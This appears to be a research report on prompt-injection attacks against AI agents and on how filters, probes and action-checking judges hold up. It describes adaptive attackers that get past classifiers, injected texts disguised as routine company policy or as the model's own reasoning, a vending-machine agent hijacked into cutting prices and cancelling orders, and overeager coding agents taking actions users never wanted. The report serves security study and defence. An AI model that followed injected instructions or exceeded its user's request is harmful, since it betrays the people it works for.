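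Lists of attacks go out of date too. The AgentDojo benchmark comes with a standard attack template, which never worked when Nasr and colleagues tried it on an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. A test that used only this template on that model would give a perfect score to a filter that did nothing. An automated attacker that could revise its text succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

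Some developers test their defences against programs that optimise attacks automatically. But they usually take a general-purpose program from earlier work, give it little computing power and do not adapt it to the defence.

Researchers also regularly broke published defences for image classifiers with variants of simple, known attacks, and programs that needed little computation did this far better than any person could. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people often do better, so Nasr and colleagues used both programs and people.

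### Twelve defences and four families of attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented their work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They tested twelve defences. Four are filters, and two others are DataSentinel and MELON. Three rely on prompts, including spotlighting and "prompt sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the outside text. The remaining three train the model on examples of attacks. Two of the twelve were designed mainly against jailbreaks.

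They considered three levels of access to the system under attack:

- With full access, the attacker can inspect the model's parameters and internal activity.
- With scores, the attacker can send any text and receives the output along with the model's probabilities.
- With output only, the attacker receives just the final text or label.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and attacks written by people. For each defence, they chose the methods they expected to work best. They also followed the defence's original test where they could, so the results can't be used to rank all twelve defences against one another.

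Nasr and colleagues collected the human attacks through an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired an AgentDojo task with a model and sometimes a defence. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they did not know which model they were attacking or that it might have a defence. The researchers recommend telling future testers about the defences, because a well-informed attacker is a harder test.

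Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% in the static test to 96% with adaptive attacks.

Spotlighting did little better. On an agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the adaptive attack succeeded in 99% of scenarios with spotlighting and 100% without it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness, but in their own tests on GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting lowered the rate from 75% to 47%. The version they describe uses delimiters, so the results may not apply to Microsoft's other two versions, datamarking and encoding.

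### What happened to the four filters

Nasr and colleagues tested ProtectAI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The first three are small text classifiers with public weights, while Model Armor is proprietary. The attacking program received each filter's score and decision. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its last column counts only the scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

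| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| ProtectAI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard's results show most clearly how a static test can overstate a filter's strength. It stopped every static attack, but the adaptive attacker got past it in 71% of scenarios, and even so it was the most resistant of the four. Its developers had set out to reduce false alarms, yet the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

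Three of the filters substantially reduced the agent's usefulness. Nasr and colleagues write that all of them did, but with Prompt Guard 2 the agent completed nearly as many tasks as before. Prompt Guard 2 also did little against the static attack, reducing its success rate from 30% of scenarios to 26%. In tests by Meta and by Dhouib and colleagues, it had prevented between half and four-fifths of AgentDojo attacks, so static results seem to depend heavily on which fixed attacks the testers choose.

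Attacks succeeded less often on GPT-5 Mini. The success rate was 75% with no filter, 49% with PIGuard, 56% with Model Armor, 75% with Prompt Guard 2 and 81% with ProtectAI. With about 80 scenarios, the six-point difference between ProtectAI and no filter could be chance, so ProtectAI probably did not make the agent easier to attack. Neither ProtectAI nor Prompt Guard 2 gave this agent any measurable protection against an adaptive attacker. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have raised the rates on GPT-5 Mini as well.

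The researchers say the filters failed because many of the successful texts looked ordinary. These texts did not seem harmful or openly tell the agent to abandon the user's request. One presented the attacker's goal as a routine step in company policy. As with the EchoLeak email, a filter could hardly flag such a text without also flagging a lot of harmless business writing.

Participants in the competition also got past the filters, producing 123 successful injections under the strictest setting and hundreds across all the filters. However, the competition results don't establish how much protection a filter gives. In the Prompt Guard 2 challenge, participants succeeded more often with the filter than without it on five of six models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 24% with the filter and 9% without it. A filter is unlikely to make injections more effective, so the difference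 probably comes from who attempted each challenge and how much practice they had.

### Why more filters do not solve the problem

A second filter might catch attacks that the first one misses. If two filters each miss 10% of the attacks on a fixed list, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both, which looks like a tenfold improvement over a single filter.

An adaptive attacker needs to get only one text past both filters. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts. Using two filters can also cause more false alarms, since filters that each flag 1% of harmless texts can together flag up to 2%.

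Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined several filters, though they give no separate figures for the combinations. They still consider filters useful, because filters are easy to add and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages fit that description, since their search looked for stock phrases. The same filter is likely to be much less effective for a company targeted by a skilled attacker.

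### Whether the attacker was too strong

Most real attackers probably lack the advantages the program had. It received the filter's score after each attempt, could query the system up to 800 times per scenario and had plenty of computing power. Someone who emails a stranger's agent usually learns nothing from the attempt and may have only a few chances before somebody notices.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether each defence works, which is separate from how many resources an attacker needs to break it. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample resources, so that a defence doesn't pass a test just because the attacker was weak. A defence can legitimately rely on computation if breaking it would take more than current technology can provide, as with encryption. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary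 processors can break in a day isn't secure in that way.

Their results also suggest that the attacker did not need all its advantages. The median successful attack on a filtered Gemini agent took 21 to 46 queries, far fewer than 800. Human participants succeeded without the automated attacker's specially prepared feedback, although they could learn a lot from watching the agent's reasoning.

At least one human participant succeeded in each of 29 scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison somewhat favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario but the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

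An attacker can also practise on a copy of a public filter such as Prompt Guard 2 and see its scores. Practice is less useful against a proprietary filter or an agent with unusual instructions and tools, because the attacker cannot be sure that the copy behaves like the original.

The objection therefore doesn't show that these filters stop a determined attacker, but it matters when estimating how often real attacks will succeed. The paper gives only rough evidence of that rate. With Gemini, for instance, adding a filter raised the median number of queries from 13 to between 21 and 46, a small increase for an automated program. Nasr and colleagues leave it to future research to determine how few resources such attacks need.

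### The Gray Swan competition

If a hostile text gets past the filter, the model can still ignore it, and developers have worked hard to make models do so. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such competition, which Gray Swan ran with leading AI companies and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of this. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

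Attacks on a model can rarely succeed and still work in many scenarios. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, because participants had more information than most real attackers. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. But the rates also average over people of very different skill, which lowers them. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark that used only strong attacks, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according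 to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate for one model can therefore differ by a factor of nine or more, depending on who is attacking and how many attempts they get.

### How a competition becomes a static test

Gray Swan turned the competition into a benchmark by selecting 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. It then ran all of them against every model. 53% of the attacks succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and 2.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

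Attacks that had beaten strong models were far more likely to work on other models. Only 44 of the selected attacks had originally broken Claude Opus 4.5, but these worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the benchmark consists of attacks on less robust models, so a strong model can score well without facing many attacks designed to beat it.

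People developed these attacks adaptively, but the benchmark replays a fixed collection, so it is a static test. Gray Swan also gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, to help the company make its models more robust. That is sensible, but it makes the benchmark a weaker test of how later models would handle new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues expect such collections to become obsolete quickly and plan to hold new competitions regularly.

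Scores on benchmarks of this kind improved quickly in 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these results from July:

| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The best model from any company other than Anthropic was Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. Anthropic has since described another of its models, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust on the benchmark.

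If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had the same independent 3.1% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 38% of the time. The measured rate was 20%, so the successes must cluster in certain scenarios, while repeated attempts fail in others. An attacker who can choose the scenario, for instance by choosing which kind of document to plant, may therefore succeed much more often than average.

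### Models trained against an automated attacker

One reason for the improvement is that developers began training models against attackers that improve along with them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of that name, which OpenAI built to find injections and trained alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As the defenders got better at resisting, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

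DataSentinel used the same basic idea as GPT-Red, but on a much smaller scale. GPT-Red's training covered web browsing, email, coding and other tools, and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

In scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks on GPT-5.1 than the human participants had. OpenAI also had it attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after giving it a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.

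Against GPT-5.6, GPT-Red's average success rate fell below 4%. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack in the 2025 competition's dataset, apart from one case that the automated grader marked wrongly. The researchers kept some types of attack and some entire applications out of GPT-5.6's training. On harder tests that used these, the model's resistance rose during training to between just over 50% and 89%, so it had learned something more general than recognising particular texts.

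Some attacks imitate the model's own written reasoning, exploiting the weakness that Ye and colleagues found in role labels. In a test that sent such attacks as chat messages, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

The figure of under 4% may overstate the danger, because OpenAI ran the test without the other protections that surround its models in use. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker, so an attacker with different methods could do better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not. They also say that GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks spread over several messages, and that robustness "remains far from solved".

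The July benchmark results are another reason for caution. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded only slightly less often against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, than against its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (20.0% against 20.8%). This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's perfect score on the 2025 attacks. The two companies probably used different collections of attacks or different settings, which would be enough to explain the discrepancy. If so, resistance to one collection of human attacks is weak evidence of resistance to another.

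### Where automated attacks fall short

Automated attackers also have limits. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted two well-known attack programs to AgentDojo and ran them on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. One program needs full access to the target model, the other needs only its output, and neither had to get past a filter in these tests.

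The program with less access did better, succeeding 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, compared with 24% for the program with full access. Changing the text at random worked about as well as using the model's internal information to guide the changes. Keeping a model's weights secret may therefore protect less against injection than expected if the attacker can still query the model.

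On GPT-5, the better program's success rate was about 5%. This is far below the 75% that Nasr and colleagues reported for the smaller GPT-5 Mini, but the two studies measured success differently. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if the attacker found one working text within 800 queries. Hofer and colleagues averaged over repeated tries with each text. When they counted every combination that broke at least once in four runs, the figure for GPT-5 rose to 30%.

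Attacks developed on one model often failed on others. Hofer and colleagues took texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The texts succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Practising on a small open model is therefore poor preparation for attacking a leading closed one, and companies can make attacks harder by limiting the suspicious queries people can send to their models. The test covered only texts from the program that needs full access. Attacks in plain language might carry over better, as those that broke Claude Opus 4.5 did in the Gray Swan tests.

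Stronger attackers also succeeded far more often. Hofer and colleagues used either GPT-5 or GPT-5 Mini to write single texts meant to work across many tasks. Against GPT-5, the texts written by GPT-5 succeeded 4.7% of the time and those written by GPT-5 Mini 0.4%. In a travel application that the attacker had not practised on, even the texts written by GPT-5 never worked against GPT-5. Some models refused to write attacks at all. Because these results depend partly on the attacking model, they may not hold for later models.

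### Google DeepMind's test with harmless actions

The second large adaptive test, published in November 2026, used a much newer attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that replayed Gray Swan attacks by then succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They ask whether this means the problem is solved.

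The test has 100 scenarios, which draw on 249 simulated tools in 53 areas such as banking, recipes and home lighting. In each scenario, the agent has almost finished a user's task when it receives a tool output that the attacker can alter. The attacker tries to make the agent call a tool from an unrelated area. In one example, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record blood pressure and heart rate readings. An attack counts as successful only if the agent calls the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended details.

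Most of these actions are deliberately harmless. A model that would otherwise follow instructions in a tool output may refuse to send money to a stranger because the request looks like theft. A harmless action gives it no such reason to refuse, so the test measures whether the model can tell whose instructions to follow. Kurakin and colleagues also point out that several harmless steps can add up to a harmful result.

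They switched off the safety classifiers and other defences that Google normally places around its Gemini models. The attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model they used for attacks. It could query the target up to 320 times per scenario but could not see the target's reasoning. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt.

| Target model | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted the full budget |
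|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, and each resisted in only one of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon did far better than any other model, but its resistance fell by 21 percentage points between 150 queries and the full budget. A larger budget might well have lowered it further.

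These figures show that near-perfect scores on replayed attacks did not mean that the models had learned to ignore instructions in tool outputs. They do not measure the chance that an attacker could use an agent to steal something, because a model that records a false heart rate might still refuse to empty a bank account. The scenarios are also synthetic, and the attacker had far more feedback than the sender of an ordinary email would get.

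The result again depended heavily on the choice of attacker. When Kurakin and colleagues used any of three weaker Gemini models as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted for at least 150 queries in all 100 scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker, it resisted in 87. An adaptive test can therefore go out of date, as a list of attacks does, when stronger attackers become available.

Attackers based on open-weight models did less well against Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted about 97% of the time when Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 was attacking, again for 150 queries. This is somewhat reassuring for now, since anyone can run those models without a company watching for misuse. However, attackers that scored well on a separate test of hacking ability generally did better here too, and open models will probably keep improving at both.

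Hiding the target model's reasoning from the attacker also helped. When the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, could read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning, Argon's resistance dropped from 100% to 92%. Companies that show users a model's full reasoning may therefore also be giving attackers useful feedback.

### A separate comparison with Google's defences on

Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's external defences switched on. A public attack tool from Meta's researchers succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and a version of Kurakin and colleagues' own attacker succeeded in 6. In the main test, without those defences, the model had resisted in only 1% of scenarios. The difference doesn't show that Google's defences stop most attacks, because almost everything else also changed between the two tests.

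| | Main test | Smaller comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Google's external defences | Off | On |
| Attacker | Gemini 4 Argon | GLM-5.3 |
| Target | Seven models | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| Scenarios | 100 new ones, harmless actions | 80 from AgentDojo, harmful actions |
| Queries per scenario | Up to 320 | 25 |

Each of the other changes alone could have lowered the number of successful attacks. The weaker attacker probably explains only part of the difference. In another of Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with the defences off, and the target resisted 150 queries in only about 11% of the new scenarios. The smaller budget, the harmful goals and the defences may explain the rest, but the published results are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

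Kurakin and colleagues' comparison does not show how much the defences add. That would require running the same attacker on the same model and scenarios, with the same number of queries, both with and without the defences, and they did not report such a test. In their comparison, an attacker using an open-weight model got past the defences in six scenarios with no more than 25 queries each.

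## The filters in Anthropic's browser and coding agents

Anthropic has published results for the same attacks on the same model with and without filters, a comparison that is missing for Google's defences. In a coding test from September 2026, the filter that screens what Claude reads cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude Opus 5 from 91% to 18%. But the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario and still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. In browser tests, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 when Anthropic combined this filter with a separate check on the agent's actions.

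### Screening web pages in Claude's browser extension

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude models read pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. When Anthropic began piloting the extension in August 2025, the company reported that 23.6% of test attacks succeeded without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Those safeguards included permissions as well as filters, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the filters alone.

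In an article published alongside the release of Claude Opus 4.5 that November, Anthropic said that classifiers scan all untrusted content before the model uses it. They look for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive parts of a page, such as fake buttons. When they find one, the system steers Claude's behaviour. Since the pilot, Anthropic had improved both the classifiers and this steering.

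It tested the old and new safeguards with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the success rate among attacks the model encountered.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
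| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards roughly halved the attack success rate in the pilot's test, but against this attacker they lowered it by only 5% to 22% in relative terms. The improved safeguards lowered it by 80% to 86%. A safeguard's measured benefit therefore depends heavily on the attacks used to test it, even when the same company runs both tests.

Anthropic trains its models on injections in simulated web pages and rewards them for refusing to comply. But the safeguards mattered more than the choice of model. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to the more robust Opus 4.5 lowered the rate of successful injections from 13.8% to 8.0%, while adding the improved safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 lowered it to 1.9%. Anthropic still considered a rate of about 1% a meaningful risk.

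### A warning on the way in, and a check on the way out

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. It originally asked for approval before doing either. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many had stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, classifiers rather than users decide which actions to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced its release as a research preview in March 2026. Anthropic made it the default on most individual and team plans that August.

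One of auto mode's two layers is an input probe that scans tool outputs, such as files, web pages and command results, before they enter the agent's context. If a text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the text as suspect and keep to the user's request. Claude still receives the text.

Because the probe only warns Claude, a false alarm does less damage than one from a filter that blocks content. Claude can still use a page of documentation that the probe wrongly flags. In Dhouib and colleagues' tests, by contrast, blocking with Prompt Guard 2 often removed information the agent needed. But Claude may disregard the warning, so detecting an attack does not necessarily stop it. Anthropic calls this filter a probe but does not say in its articles on auto mode whether it reads Claude's internal activity.

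The other layer is a language model (Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the system) that judges the agent's tool calls before they run. It receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the tool outputs or Claude's explanations. An attacker's text therefore can't address this judge directly, unlike in Marco Buono's early example.

In the accountant's case, the judge would receive the employee's question about wages and the agent's attempt to email payroll totals to someone outside the company. It could block the email without seeing the tool output that prompted it. But without tool outputs, the judge sometimes cannot determine whether the agent found a detail, such as the number of a job to cancel, or made it up.

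The judge skips file reads and searches because they change nothing, and edits inside the project's folder because the programmer can review and undo them later. When it blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

To save computation, the judge first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, and reasons about it only if the decision was to block. The table shows the errors before and after adding the reasoning step.

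| Test of the action check | Quick answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted, allowed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out, allowed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removed most false alarms but let through about three times as many harmful actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. Those cases involved an overeager agent and no attacker.

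Anthropic gives no detection or false-positive rate for the input probe, either in its two detailed articles on auto mode or in the injection results for Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. This gap is important even for a filter that only warns, because constant warnings made an agent complete fewer of its ordinary tasks in Dong and colleagues' tests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the action check with the human approval it replaces. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers who had already received 50 or more requests rejected only about 5%. The testers may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own projects. Even so, approval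 requests probably provide little protection when they arrive all day.

### What the input probe adds by itself

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on safety and abilities, with each major model. For prompt injection, the cards give the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

The February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much repeated attempts can help an attacker. In a test where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, VentureBeat reported. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later tests of this kind. If the February test also had 14, the safeguards protected only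 three more scenarios.

For coding, the cards report results with the input probe but without the action check, which isolates the probe's effect. The attacker was Shade, an automated system from Gray Swan, which trained it on the test's 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against the newer ones. The table combines results from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 and its September card for Fable 5.1. The September results are for a stronger version of Shade. All the models had extended reasoning switched on.

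| Attacker | Model | Attempts that succeeded, without probe | With probe | Scenarios broken, without probe | With probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| July | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Stronger | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Stronger | Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
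| Stronger | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

In July the probe stopped about two-thirds of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded on both models. Against the stronger attacker, it stopped four-fifths of such attempts on Opus 5 but only a fifth on Sonnet 5. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Sonnet 5 resisted most of these attacks without the probe, so perhaps the ones that still worked were less obvious, and a filter would tend to miss them too.

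For a persistent attacker, the filter mostly caused a delay. If the stronger attacker's chance of success had been the same in every Opus 5 scenario, it would have needed between five and six attempts on average with the probe and about one without it. That difference would matter to someone who can send only one email but not to a program that can make 200 attempts.

Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test and does not expect real attackers to have such advantages. But the attacker practised on earlier models, and Anthropic does not report training it against the probe itself. Judging by Nasr and colleagues' results with other filters, an attacker who could adapt to the probe would probably get past it more often.

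Results from different tests can't be read as a trend. The attack success rate was 0% against Opus 4.6 in a coding test in February, 7.03% against Opus 4.8 in May, and 0.56% against Opus 5 in July. In September, it was 90.93% against the same Opus 5 model with a new attacker.

The probe usually added less on graphical interfaces. In July it lowered the share of successful attempts on Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 7 to 8 out of 14, which could easily be chance. The probe may add less there because the agent works from screenshots. Some of the general models in the BrowseSafe++ tests were also worse at detecting injections in screenshots than in text.

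A mistake in the July card made Opus 5 look more robust on these interfaces than it was. Gray Swan later discovered that the runs labelled "without thinking" for the newest models had used extended reasoning. With reasoning off, the attack success rate for Opus 5 was 3.57%, compared with the 0.39% in the July card. The probe lowered the corrected rate only to 3.29%, but it lowered the rate for Sonnet 5 from 4.86% to 1.04%.

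### How one filter weakened the defence against injection

Anthropic also runs classifiers that look for misuse, such as requests for help with hacking. When the hacking classifier flags a request to one of the newer models, the system can instead get the answer from Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack.

From September, Anthropic's injection tests included this switch, as its products do. In the coding test with the original version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time on those requests and never on the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. The attack success rate for Opus 5 also rose, from 0.56% in July to 2.68%, probably because Opus 4.8 answered more than half of the requests meant for Opus 5.

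The stronger attacker also never succeeded on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered, of which there were 2,826. All of its successes came through Opus 4.8. This does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other requests, because the hacking classifier sent the attacks most likely to look like hacking to Opus 4.8, the older model.

Injections in a coding project often involve commands that look like hacking, so the requests most likely to contain an attack may go to the less robust model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The switch did no measurable harm in Gray Swan's own benchmark, where attacks rarely worked on either model.

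### Zero successful attacks in the browser

For its browser test in July, Anthropic used 129 web environments that it had kept out of the models' training. VentureBeat describes the attackers as professional red-teamers, people paid to test a system by attacking it. They had ten attempts in each environment, or 1,290 in all, and Anthropic chose environments where the model was certain to encounter the attack. For the September test, it used a new set of 110 environments. The models ran inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, once with no safeguards and once in auto mode.

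| Test | Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Auto mode | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| July | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| July | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| July | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| September | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% | 18 of 110 | 1 of 110 |
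| September | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| September | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in May, gave a rate of 0.5% with safeguards. The July figure of 0.08%, for auto mode, reflects a single successful attempt.

The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The results for weaker models are better evidence for auto mode than the zero for Opus 5, which already resisted more than 96% of attempts without help. About 400 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and only one succeeded with auto mode. Against Mythos 5, the number fell from about 380 to none.

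The table also shows that, in the same July scenarios, replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 lowered the attack success rate from 31.5% to 3.70% with no filter on either model. Some of this improvement probably comes from training against injections, though the models differ in other ways. A more robust model and auto mode each stop most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, so their effects overlap and cannot simply be added.

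How much the input probe contributed to the zero rate in the browser is unknown, because auto mode combines it with the action check and no browser run tested the probe alone. Claude Cowork runs the probe even when the user has not chosen auto mode, so many users could judge how well protected they are from a figure for the probe alone. In the coding tests, the probe alone never brought the rate to zero for Opus 5, which suggests that the action check also helped in the browser.

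No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. The attackers' methods matter more than this margin. Anthropic describes the July test as adaptive because the attackers refined their texts against the model, but it does not report that they revised them in response to auto mode. In September, Anthropic replayed attacks written against an older model, Opus 4.7, on the newer models, so the test was static for the newer models.

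Four Signals' *Prompt Injection in Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) highlighted an August report on the security blog Embrace The Red, in which an injection succeeded against auto mode in small samples. The report is compatible with the browser results because it concerned Claude Code and, like EchoLeak, shows that an attack is possible but not how often one would succeed.

Anthropic says that auto mode relies on classifiers and "therefore does not eliminate risk", and it advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its engineers had earlier said that letting 17% of overeager actions through was an improvement for people who had switched off approvals altogether, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks each action carefully.

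The action check has improved since then. Apollo Research, a British AI safety testing company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more information about the project, such as whether its code is public. The judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. It also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate set that Anthropic never received, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

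Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test. But it also reports that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions under some conditions.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, and Kurakin and colleagues tested the Gemini models, without the protections that normally surround them, so OpenAI's and Google's main results do not show what their filters add.

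Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned the test that comes closest to comparing an OpenAI product with and without its filter. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access to the computer, and 5.83% of the time when Codex's automatic reviewer checked its actions. The reviewer therefore prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

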